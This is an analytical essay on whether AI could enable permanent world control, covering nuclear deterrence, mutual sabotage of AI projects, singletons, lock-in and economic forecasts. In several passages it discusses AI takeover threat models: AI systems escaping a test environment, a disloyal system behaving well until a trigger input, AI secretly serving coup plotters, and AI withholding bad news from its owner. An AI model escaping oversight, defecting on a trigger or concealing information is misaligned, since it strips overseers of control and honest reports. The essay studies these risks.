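V* is the smallest gain that would justify striking, I is the cost of the attack itself, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the attack prevents any retaliation. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, an attacker with a 50% chance of preventing retaliation would have to gain at least 1,020. At 90% the figure falls to about 122, and at 99% to about 20. AI could therefore weaken deterrence just by making a government much more confident that an attack would work, whether or not that confidence was justified.

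The paper contrasts nuclear rivalry with a race to AGI. It argues that the loser of an AGI race can't strike back, because whoever gets AGI first and keeps it under control will dominate in every field. But this is an assumption of its model. If the loser had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, it could still strike back.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and security, argued in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence would probably hold. An attacker would have to disable almost all of a rival's weapons at once, without being able to rehearse on the real targets, because the defender would need only a few surviving weapons to retaliate. The defender could also use AI to hide its forces and deceive the attacker, and would not need the best AI to do so. A president who attacked in the belief that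 an AI system had located every enemy weapon would risk losing whole cities if the system was wrong.

They also doubt that technological superiority brings political control, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those wars were limited, and a government willing to use any means might have done better. Control therefore also depends heavily on what a leader is willing to do.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. He thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept attackers from disarming their rivals, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence against missiles is hopeless. If AI brought the interceptor down to $100,000, defence would cost less than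 attack, and the leading country could strike first and intercept any missiles that survived.

His own forecast is a tenfold saving, but the example needs a hundredfold one. A tenfold saving would lower the interceptor's cost to $1 million, which only makes the two sides equal. The example also requires the lagging country to keep paying the old price for its missiles, although cheaper AI from a year or two earlier could help that country too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures available to a nuclear power.

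Speed matters more here than the final level of technology. Winter-Levy says the critical comparison is between how fast a leader can turn AI progress into military advantage and how fast its rivals can adapt. Rivals could move, hide or add weapons if AI improved over ten years, but if it improved within months, the leader might have a short period in which a strike looked possible. Winter-Levy adds that rivals would notice a vast building programme but might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected.

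Nuclear deterrence would make it hard to turn a lead in AI into control of the world. Nuclear-armed countries other than the United States contain about two-fifths of the world's people. As long as they could refuse American orders, the United States could not come close to ruling 95% of humanity, however rich it became. The same would be true of China.

AI can make deterrence more dangerous without ending it. *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026) argues that AI changes the conditions for stability by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and Zatsepina (2026) warns that it could make nuclear powers misread one another. A government that merely feared losing its ability to retaliate might put its missiles on higher alert, which would make a false alarm more likely to start a war.

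### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

A country that saw a rival pulling ahead could try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival control of the world. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's work on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt to race ahead.

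Such sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort. The threat would work best early, while the leader's AI was still too weak to protect it. AI projects also depend on large data centres, which are much harder to hide than submarines.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), because deterrence would slow down both sides. But they think it could weaken, because AI may improve surveillance and security enough to make covert sabotage impossible. A government could then threaten only a missile attack, and would have to choose between letting its rival win and risking a war.

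Critics also doubt that states could tell when to act. This is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. In the nuclear case, each side knew what it had to deter, and a missile launch is hard to miss. The Modern War Institute draws a comparison with 1949, when American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, and some American officials still refused to believe it. A model that had begun to improve itself would leave no such physical trace. A state might act too late if it waited for certainty, or attack a project that posed no threat if it acted on suspicion. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that the standoff would be stable.

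Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied to the critics that capable states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, since none would passively let a rival gain an advantage it could never overcome. They think the useful question is how to turn that impulse into something stable. Their prediction about motives is plausible, but the Soviet Union had strong motives to prevent the American bomb, and its spies copied the project without stopping it.

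The claim about control depends less on whether MAIM would keep the peace than on whether it would keep one party from winning. Sabotage that delayed a leader by six months could erase a six-month lead, even if it did no lasting damage. But a leader can also sabotage its rivals. Davidson told Kokotajlo that the strongest argument for expecting one company to dominate was that it might use sabotage to keep everyone else from building a superintelligence for years.

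In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They advise the United States to make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to survive coming second for a while. If several large countries did this, a lead would be worth less.

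### What a state, a small group or an AI system would need

A government that wanted to rule the world with AI would have to get the companies that own the best systems to work for it and stop them from selling too much abroad. It would also have to overcome or outlast its rivals' nuclear forces. After that it would need to police billions of foreigners, perhaps with AI in place of the officials and soldiers that past empires relied on. It would start with large advantages, including an army, the power to tax and a legal claim to be obeyed at home, but its own voters, courts and allies could obstruct it.

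A small group, such as politicians, generals or the heads of an AI company, would first need to control a state or something as powerful as one. If AI systems did most of the work of the government and the army, and secretly obeyed the group, the group would no longer need thousands of people to go along with a coup. It would then face all the obstacles abroad that a government faces. Davidson thinks it could be more willing than an elected government to cut off trade, because it might care less about making its own country poorer.

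A company could in theory take control without a coup by outgrowing every country. Davidson estimates that the world's productive buildings and machines are worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of them would have to double its stock every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake everyone else. He had expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. He later decided that the company's AI would be much better than early AGI by the time it mattered, which made the scenario more plausible, but he would still bet against it.

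In a discussion of Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly calculated that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would give a project with a $1 billion budget only a modest share of world output. He thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its property confiscated than to get away with taking everyone else's. AI companies have grown enormously since then, so they would need a smaller rise in productivity to reach the same share, but governments can still use the police to seize their data centres.

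An AI system acting for itself would need goals that made power worth having, and it would need to escape its developers' control. It would then have to keep enough computers running to think and act, even though it would legally own nothing and people could cut off the electricity. The step with the most evidence is escape, which the models in OpenAI's test managed temporarily in July. They did not hold on to computers against determined opposition or get anyone to obey them.

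Such a system might not have to fight people directly. Kokotajlo suggested in the same discussion that an AI takeover could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. This resembles what Cortés did with his local allies. An AI might also be less reluctant than people to use its advantage. Walker notes in *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, that human considerations kept the United States from exploiting its nuclear monopoly and that a dominant AI might have few of them. That depends on its training, since developers try to give AI systems scruples too.

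These possibilities can lead to one another. If a government handed its army to AI systems in order to dominate its rivals, it would be easier for anyone who secretly controlled those systems to stage a coup, or for the systems themselves to take over if nobody controlled them. Rendall and colleagues therefore argue that an analysis of the race is incomplete if it considers only which country might win.

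### How close the leaders are in late 2026

No developer's public models are far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. In the 2025 discussion, Davidson took three months as a typical lead for one American company over the next. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the country most able to challenge an American lead may not be trying as hard as American politicians assume.

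A developer could be further ahead than its public models suggest, because companies use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. A state with a secret project could also be further ahead than it appears. But a hidden lead of several years seems unlikely, because employees change jobs, companies publish results, and rivals study one another's products.

A lead of a few months would ordinarily be too short to conquer anything, but it could matter if AI improved fast enough. Chan and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has recently doubled every 4.5 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has software about 2.5 times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival can make up the difference with 2.5 times as many chips. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the leader would be more than 13 doublings ahead. Its software would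 be about 10,000 times as efficient, and no rival could buy enough chips to make up the difference.

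## How to judge whether such control would last

Suppose a government used such a lead to take over the world, and its rule collapsed 90 years later. It would have ruled more people than any empire in history, but for about as long as the Mongols did. Afterwards, people could set up new states, as the subjects of past empires did. If its rule never ended, nobody born later would have that chance. Much of the difference between AI-based control and an ordinary world takeover therefore depends on whether that control would be permanent.

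Evidence that AI could help a dictatorship outlast the Roman Empire would be far from enough to show that it could make one permanent. By Taagepera's measure, large states have lasted a median of 130 years. If their risk of decline was the same every year, it was about 1 in 190. A world government would need to lower that risk to about 1 in 1,400 a year to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, and to about 1 in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of lasting a million.

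### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule. Countries could form a singleton by agreement, without a world takeover. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent arms races and other problems that separate states cannot solve, and that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form one eventually.

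He also warns that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. People can leave a badly run country or demand what people in neighbouring countries have, and those neighbours can overtake or invade it. A singleton has no neighbours, so it would face none of these pressures.

Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. This is partly true by definition, because a government that could no longer prevent such challenges would no longer be a singleton. The claim that a real government could gain and keep this power needs evidence.

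### Would AI remove the limits on past conquerors?

Dictators have had most to fear from their own soldiers and officials. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik examined how 303 authoritarian rulers lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional handovers. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. Even an uprising often needs insiders' help. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after the army refused to keep using force against protesters.

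Obedient machines in the army and police would remove this danger, but somebody would still have to give them orders and update their software. A dictator who replaced 500,000 soldiers with robots, and had ten engineers maintain the software, would depend heavily on those ten. If AI did the engineering too, the dictator would depend on AI that perhaps nobody could check.

AI might also keep death from ending a ruler's control, either through medical research or by producing a program that imitates the ruler. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) found that since the Cold War, authoritarian rulers who had held power for at least 20 years left office most often by dying, in 31% of cases. But regimes usually survive a ruler's death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability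 reigns*, the regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

A ruler's death may do more to change a regime's policies than to end the regime. After Mao died in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party kept power, but his successors opened the economy to markets. Writing for Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan called succession the key to how long totalitarian rule lasts, and considered any technology that helped solve the succession problem a great danger.

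In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict, because each might pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin would also be willing to kill each other for power.

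Rulers today receive messages in seconds, but the messages may still be false. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that many long-serving dictators surround themselves with "yes men", lose touch with the public and make mistakes. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, expects technology to greatly increase how much a government can see and control. An AI system could compare a governor's reports with satellite pictures and bank records, which would make it hard for the governor to hide a famine. But a system trained to please its owner might not tell the ruler about the bad news it found.

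Close surveillance would also cost a great deal at first. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning an AI watcher to every person. In 2022, renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times gross world product. To bring the cost down to 1% of that year's gross world product, prices would have to fall about 700-fold, which would take 11 to 37 years at the past rates of decline they cite. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

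Karnofsky thinks outside rivals are the limit on a ruler's power that technology seems least likely to remove, since two very advanced governments could still attack each other. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of Svolik's 303 rulers, but rivals also matter in peacetime. Caplan argued that a totalitarian state with free neighbours must either let its future leaders learn from abroad, where they may lose faith in the system, or fall behind. He therefore saw movement towards world government as the great political danger. A ruler who controlled 95% of humanity would still have neighbours, so the case that control would be permanent is strongest when it is complete, which is also the hardest kind of control to win.

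### How an institution might last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that it would be feasible to use AI to preserve an institution and its goals for at least millions of years. They do not claim that anyone is likely to do so.

The institution would first have to store its goals. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought, so later judges have to guess how it applies to new inventions. The institution's founders could instead store an AI system that had learned their goals in detail, and start a fresh copy for each hard case. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

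Extra copies would protect the stored system from damage. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and a computer resets every copy to the majority value at the end of the year. With three copies, the digit is lost only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, a chance of about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and it keeps falling quickly as the institution adds more. If the institution kept the copies on different continents, no single earthquake or fire could destroy them all.

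Perfect storage would not be enough to keep the institution loyal, because its AI systems would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often, testing them in simulated crises, and having systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, tell them the facts in different orders and check whether they agreed. If they kept disagreeing, it could forbid the question, or halt progress in philosophy and technology. AI systems would also do every essential job, from generating electricity to commanding the army, so people could not bring the institution down by striking or mutinying.

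Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, that its makers could give it the goals they intend, and that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. On these assumptions, they consider the parts of their argument about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every way in which goals might drift. They are most confident about the stability of a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

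The argument about storage is strong because engineers already use error correction. But the calculation is valid only if copies fail independently, and copies of one AI system would share its weaknesses. An argument that turned one robot guard against the government might turn a million of them at once. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on decisions, which would help only if the systems did not share the same flaw. They are also unsure about cybersecurity, since a hack might do far more damage where power is highly centralised.

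The loyalty of the AI systems is a much weaker point. A permanent regime would need systems that never betrayed it in a way that mattered, and in July OpenAI failed to keep two models inside a test environment. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw a signal that its testers were unable to fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. Finnveden and colleagues would closely supervise a system whenever it received such an input. They add that a dominant institution could take its time and use AI no more capable than people, which would be easier to make safe. This is a fair answer for an institution that is already dominant, but one still fighting for control would have to use whatever AI it had.

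Control could last even if rulers were not completely secure at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. For this to work, the risk of collapse has to shrink from one period to the next. If it stayed at 10%, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Dictatorships offer a modest precedent, since Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that coups become less likely the longer a ruler stays in power.

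### Resources beyond Earth

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. With enough raw materials, an economy that used all of the sun's energy might produce about a billion times as much as one confined to Earth. In a Forethought post on outgrowing the world, Davidson therefore considers what would happen if one country seized most of the resources in space.

Davidson cautions that this may only entrench a country that is already dominant. One might expect a country with 60% of world output to get about 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake and hurried to claim their share. It would get much more only if moving first brought a large advantage, a question he leaves open. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country had 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. Once technology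 stopped improving, other countries could catch up. If the leader had taken 90% of the solar system by then, the others would have equally good technology but only 10% of the resources.

The country would also have to keep what it took. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the sun produces enough energy within minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. But the claim about defense is untested, and MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage on Earth.

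Rulers would again face the risk that distant governors rebel, since a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the sun. Finnveden and colleagues answer that settlers with stable goals would keep following the original plan without orders. Permanent control of space therefore depends on the same unproven loyalty as permanent control of the Earth.

### Drift, splits and a short record

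In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Cities and nations can last for many centuries, yet their values often change greatly, and old software gradually stops working well. Resets answer part of this objection, because a nation changes as new people replace the old, whereas an AI system can be restored to an earlier state. But software often decays because the machines and programs around it change, and a reset would likewise leave an AI system out of date in a changed world. The institution would then have to either let the system learn, and risk its values drifting, or stop the world from changing.

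Hanson adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien rivals in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end their scenario. But a regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent for any human purpose.

The ruling group could also quarrel, even if its machines were loyal. Ten people who had taken over the world together would still have to decide which of them the machines obeyed, and Svolik's figures show how often insiders remove a ruler. A regime can survive such a quarrel, as the Soviet one did when Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but a winner with different aims could undo what the group had meant to make permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think that parties who disagree could build a compromise into the AI systems that enforce it. This might work if all ten could check what the systems would do, but the group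 would have to stay together until the compromise was in place.

Technology may help dissidents too. Bostrom suggests that cryptography, which lets people hide their communication and trade from the government, could make some centralised singletons harder to form. But if machines did all the essential work, dissidents who plotted in perfect secrecy would still have no soldiers to win over and no workers to call out on strike. They would need a weapon or a hack that could cripple the whole system, and nobody knows whether a government could always prevent that.

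Defenders of the claim have the weakest answer to the objection that history is too short. States have existed for about 5,000 years, so a claim about the next million years covers a period 200 times as long. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles. This shows that constant change in the past need not continue, but it gives no reason to think that societies behave like roulette wheels. Finnveden and colleagues explain how AI could remove each known reason why states have fallen. But a list of reasons made in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons, and a list meant to cover a million years probably has larger gaps.

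Even people who worry about permanent control are cautious about predicting it. Karnofsky called lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, describes such an outcome as not particularly likely but too serious to dismiss. AI could plausibly keep a regime in power far longer than any modern dictatorship has lasted, because loyal machines would remove the most common way dictators fall, but there is little basis for confidence that the regime would last millions of years.

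### Losing options without a ruler

Humanity could also lose options permanently without anyone ruling the world. Extinction is the clearest example. Finnveden and colleagues give another, in which many independent groups send settlers into space in different directions. After that, humanity might never again be able to make an agreement that binds everyone, such as a ban on a weapon.

Karnofsky describes a future of endless military competition among digital people, meaning minds that run on computers. The most aggressive and hardest-working might come to fill most of the galaxy and do little except gather resources. No one would rule them, but a rival would replace any that stopped.

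Parents could also close off options. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. If every generation made the next one share its moral views, those views could last indefinitely without a government to enforce them. If slave-owning societies had been able to do this, their descendants might never have objected to slavery.

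## How to check the claim against data and forecasts

People can check some parts of the claim fairly soon, though not whether a regime would last a million years. Developers publish a new model's scores on AI tests within weeks. Productivity statistics reflect what firms have already done with AI, which they may do years after the technology makes it possible. These statistics can help test the claim about the size of the change, but they wouldn't help anyone foresee a coup. Interest rates on long-term bonds depend partly on what investors expect over the next few decades, and surveys record what experts and the public expect.

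### Productivity

If AI were already transforming the American economy, labour productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, should be rising much faster than it used to. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, compared with an average rise of 2.2% a year since 1947. At the latest rate, output per hour doubles in about 29 years instead of 32. An economy growing explosively, at 30% a year, would double its output in less than three years.

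The same release shows that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. This means that productivity rose by about 1.2% in three months and would rise by 4.9% if it kept up that pace for a year, which it rarely does. Quarterly figures fluctuate for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. In 2020, they rose partly because the pandemic had put many low-paid workers out of work, which raised the average output of those who remained.

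The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its figures. Its first estimate of growth in the quarter, 3.6%, was lower than the revised one, as was the estimate for the year in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The revision raised the yearly figure by 0.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between that figure and the long-run average.

A longer comparison gives more support for an effect from AI. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. However, the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth between 2007 and 2019 was unusually slow. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, so factories have not contributed to the gains. The share of output that goes to workers was 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Many models of automation predict such a fall,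 but the share has been declining since about 2000, so AI can explain at most the latest part of the decline.

World economic growth has been weak. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* that the World Bank expected growth of 2.5% in 2026, the lowest rate outside a recession in nearly 20 years.

All this is evidence against predictions that AI would have transformed the economy by now. It is much weaker evidence about 2040, because both the formula for accelerating growth and the history of electric factories allow for decades of ordinary growth first. The evidence against Davidson's view would be much stronger if AI could do nearly all paid work cheaply and growth still stayed at 2% or 3% for another ten years.

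The data should be more informative by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the American economy. By 2030, AI makes GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would otherwise have been, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, these gains would add about 0.4, 2 or 7 percentage points a year to growth. The extreme gain would be obvious, but economists could easily miss the modest one among the usual ups and downs.

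### Could growth look normal until people had lost control?

In the 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that AI could put people past a "point of no return" before it raised economic growth. At that point, people would lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. He reasoned that more capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but that each might require different abilities and take a different amount of time, so they might not happen together.

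He imagined a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. No firm would use it to replace an accountant, but it might be clever enough to convince a government that its safeguards worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Speeding up the whole economy is also slow because firms have to design products, test them and build factories, whereas a political faction can sometimes win power within months. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI out of the economy to stop each other from copying it.

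Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output did not really pick up until around 1850. The comparison is open to dispute, because no European power could yet have conquered India or China in 1700, and Europeans took most of the African interior only after they had industrialised. When a reader questioned the figures, Kokotajlo conceded that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, though he thought most of his points still held.

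Christiano was not convinced either. He expected growth to accelerate first, because firms could bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions. Kokotajlo described his own arguments as inconclusive and claimed only that output is a poor guide to when people might lose control.

That modest conclusion seems right, but it makes the claim about control harder to test. If growth can be normal just before a takeover, then normal growth is no evidence against one, and a believer could keep the claim through decades of ordinary statistics. To make the claim testable, the believer has to name something else that should happen first. Kokotajlo's essay suggests some candidates, such as smaller failures that serve as warnings, and how many projects have the most capable AI. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a warning of this kind. However, several companies have models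 close in capability to the best, which makes an early takeover by any one of them less likely.

The same defence does not work for the claim about size. If AI left output, health and everything else we can measure unchanged, it would not have changed human life more than the industrial revolution did.

### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) bases a test on this. Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in 2050, or expects AI to kill everyone before then, may as well take a holiday now and might borrow to pay for it. If many people expected either outcome, fewer would lend and more would want to borrow, so real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise.

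In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly:

r = ρ + γg + h

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, h is the yearly risk that everyone dies, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 10% risk of extinction each year, it would be 13%.

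Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time, or else financial markets are badly wrong about it. They thought markets deserved some trust because prices combine the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are mistaken.

But investors might also think that transformative AI is possible without thinking it likely. Suppose growth will be 2% a year for the next 20 years, and then has some chance of being 30% a year for ten years. Otherwise it stays at 2%. With the same impatience and the same γ, a 30-year bond would have to pay:

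| Chance of explosive growth in years 21 to 30 | Real interest rate per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

If investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth, interest rates hardly rise, because savers mainly want to protect themselves in case the boom never comes. Nobody could tell such a small rise apart from the effect of extra government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently expect explosive growth, but investors could still give it a small chance.

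The link between wealth and saving is also less simple than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of today's goods in the future would make saving less attractive, but people might save to buy a new good, such as a treatment for ageing. They might also save more if they expected AI to take their jobs, or if they thought whoever owned the most capital when AI arrived would own most of the world afterwards. People who fear extinction may not spend much more, since they would need the money if they were wrong. Traders who bet on extinction could not collect their winnings if it happened.

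The real rate on thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. Larger government debts and the central bank's fight against inflation explain at least part of the rise. For late 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030*, a simulation of the American economy, assumes a central bank rate of 3.75% and inflation of about 2.9%. This would put the short-term real rate a little below 1%, but the central bank sets that rate to manage inflation, so it is weak evidence about 2050. These rates are far from what the model would predict if investors were sure of explosive growth.

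### Five tests of a break with the past

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies or breaking from it in what the paper calls a singularity.

The forecastability test is whether simple trends still predict AI's performance, and they largely do. The scores of the best reasoning models have risen at a steady rate since late 2024 in Epoch AI's index, and Google reported a steady rise in its own. By this test AI is still developing normally, but the test can't rule out very fast change, because an economy that grew by exactly 30% every year would also be easy to forecast.

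As evidence of self-improvement, Makrehchi would look for AI systems that materially improve their own training, testing or use without human oversight. Anthropic estimates that in August Claude led about a quarter of the company's research but did none of it entirely alone, which does not meet this condition. The rapid rise since February points towards a break. The condition is also very strict, because AI research could become ten times as fast with people still supervising all of it.

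Makrehchi thinks shortages of computing power, energy and data would limit AI. These shortages still exist. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, list limited energy, limited chips and the pace of data-centre construction among the things that could slow AI's spread. But chips would also be scarce early in an explosion because demand would be so high, so we can't tell from a shortage alone which path AI is on.

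Governance is working if audits, safety tests and incident reports reduce harm faster than new AI creates it. Brandt and Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035. The experts agreed that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming, but disagreed about nearly everything else. Their answers are opinions about readiness and don't measure harm. A rising count of incidents would also be inconclusive, since it could mean that AI had become more dangerous, that more people were using it, or that companies were reporting incidents more honestly.

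Finally, society might absorb AI over several years or be overwhelmed within months. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, found no significant effect of AI on the labour market, even among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. However, one American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. Low unemployment could mean that society is absorbing AI well or that there has not yet been much to absorb.

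Makrehchi's five tests, particularly those of self-improvement and governance, bear more on the claim about control than on the size of a change, which they were not meant to measure. Makrehchi treats the industrial revolution as a rapid shift that institutions eventually absorbed, so AI could change the world just as much and still count as an ordinary technology on all five tests.

### What forecasters expect

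In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 2047. Both dates depend on a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and be on sale at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

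The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent in each group thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%. Without it, the chance would be about 20%, and the date by which AGI becomes more likely than not would move from 2050 to the late 2050s. The panel members were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that presented a forecast of the panel's later verdict as the probability of the event itself.

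Another question in the survey addresses the claim about size more directly. It used a scale on which credit cards are a technology of the decade, electricity a technology of the century and agriculture a technology of the millennium. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be comparable to agriculture's or greater by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. These are high probabilities for such a large change. The experts' figure also seems high next to their 20% for AGI by 2039, although the first is an average and the second comes from medians. Some may think AI can match agriculture's impact without meeting the definition of AGI. Others may find it easier to imagine a great impact than to say what it would be.

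Economists who had to forecast numbers expected much less growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical forecast for American growth up to 2030 was about 2.5% a year. Respondents also considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 5.3%. Erdil and Besiroglu would give AI like that about an even chance of causing growth of 30% a year.

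Only 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues approached completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for the shortage of North American and senior respondents, which made little difference to the main results. The weighting could not correct for people who declined because they thought the subject was silly or too important for a survey.

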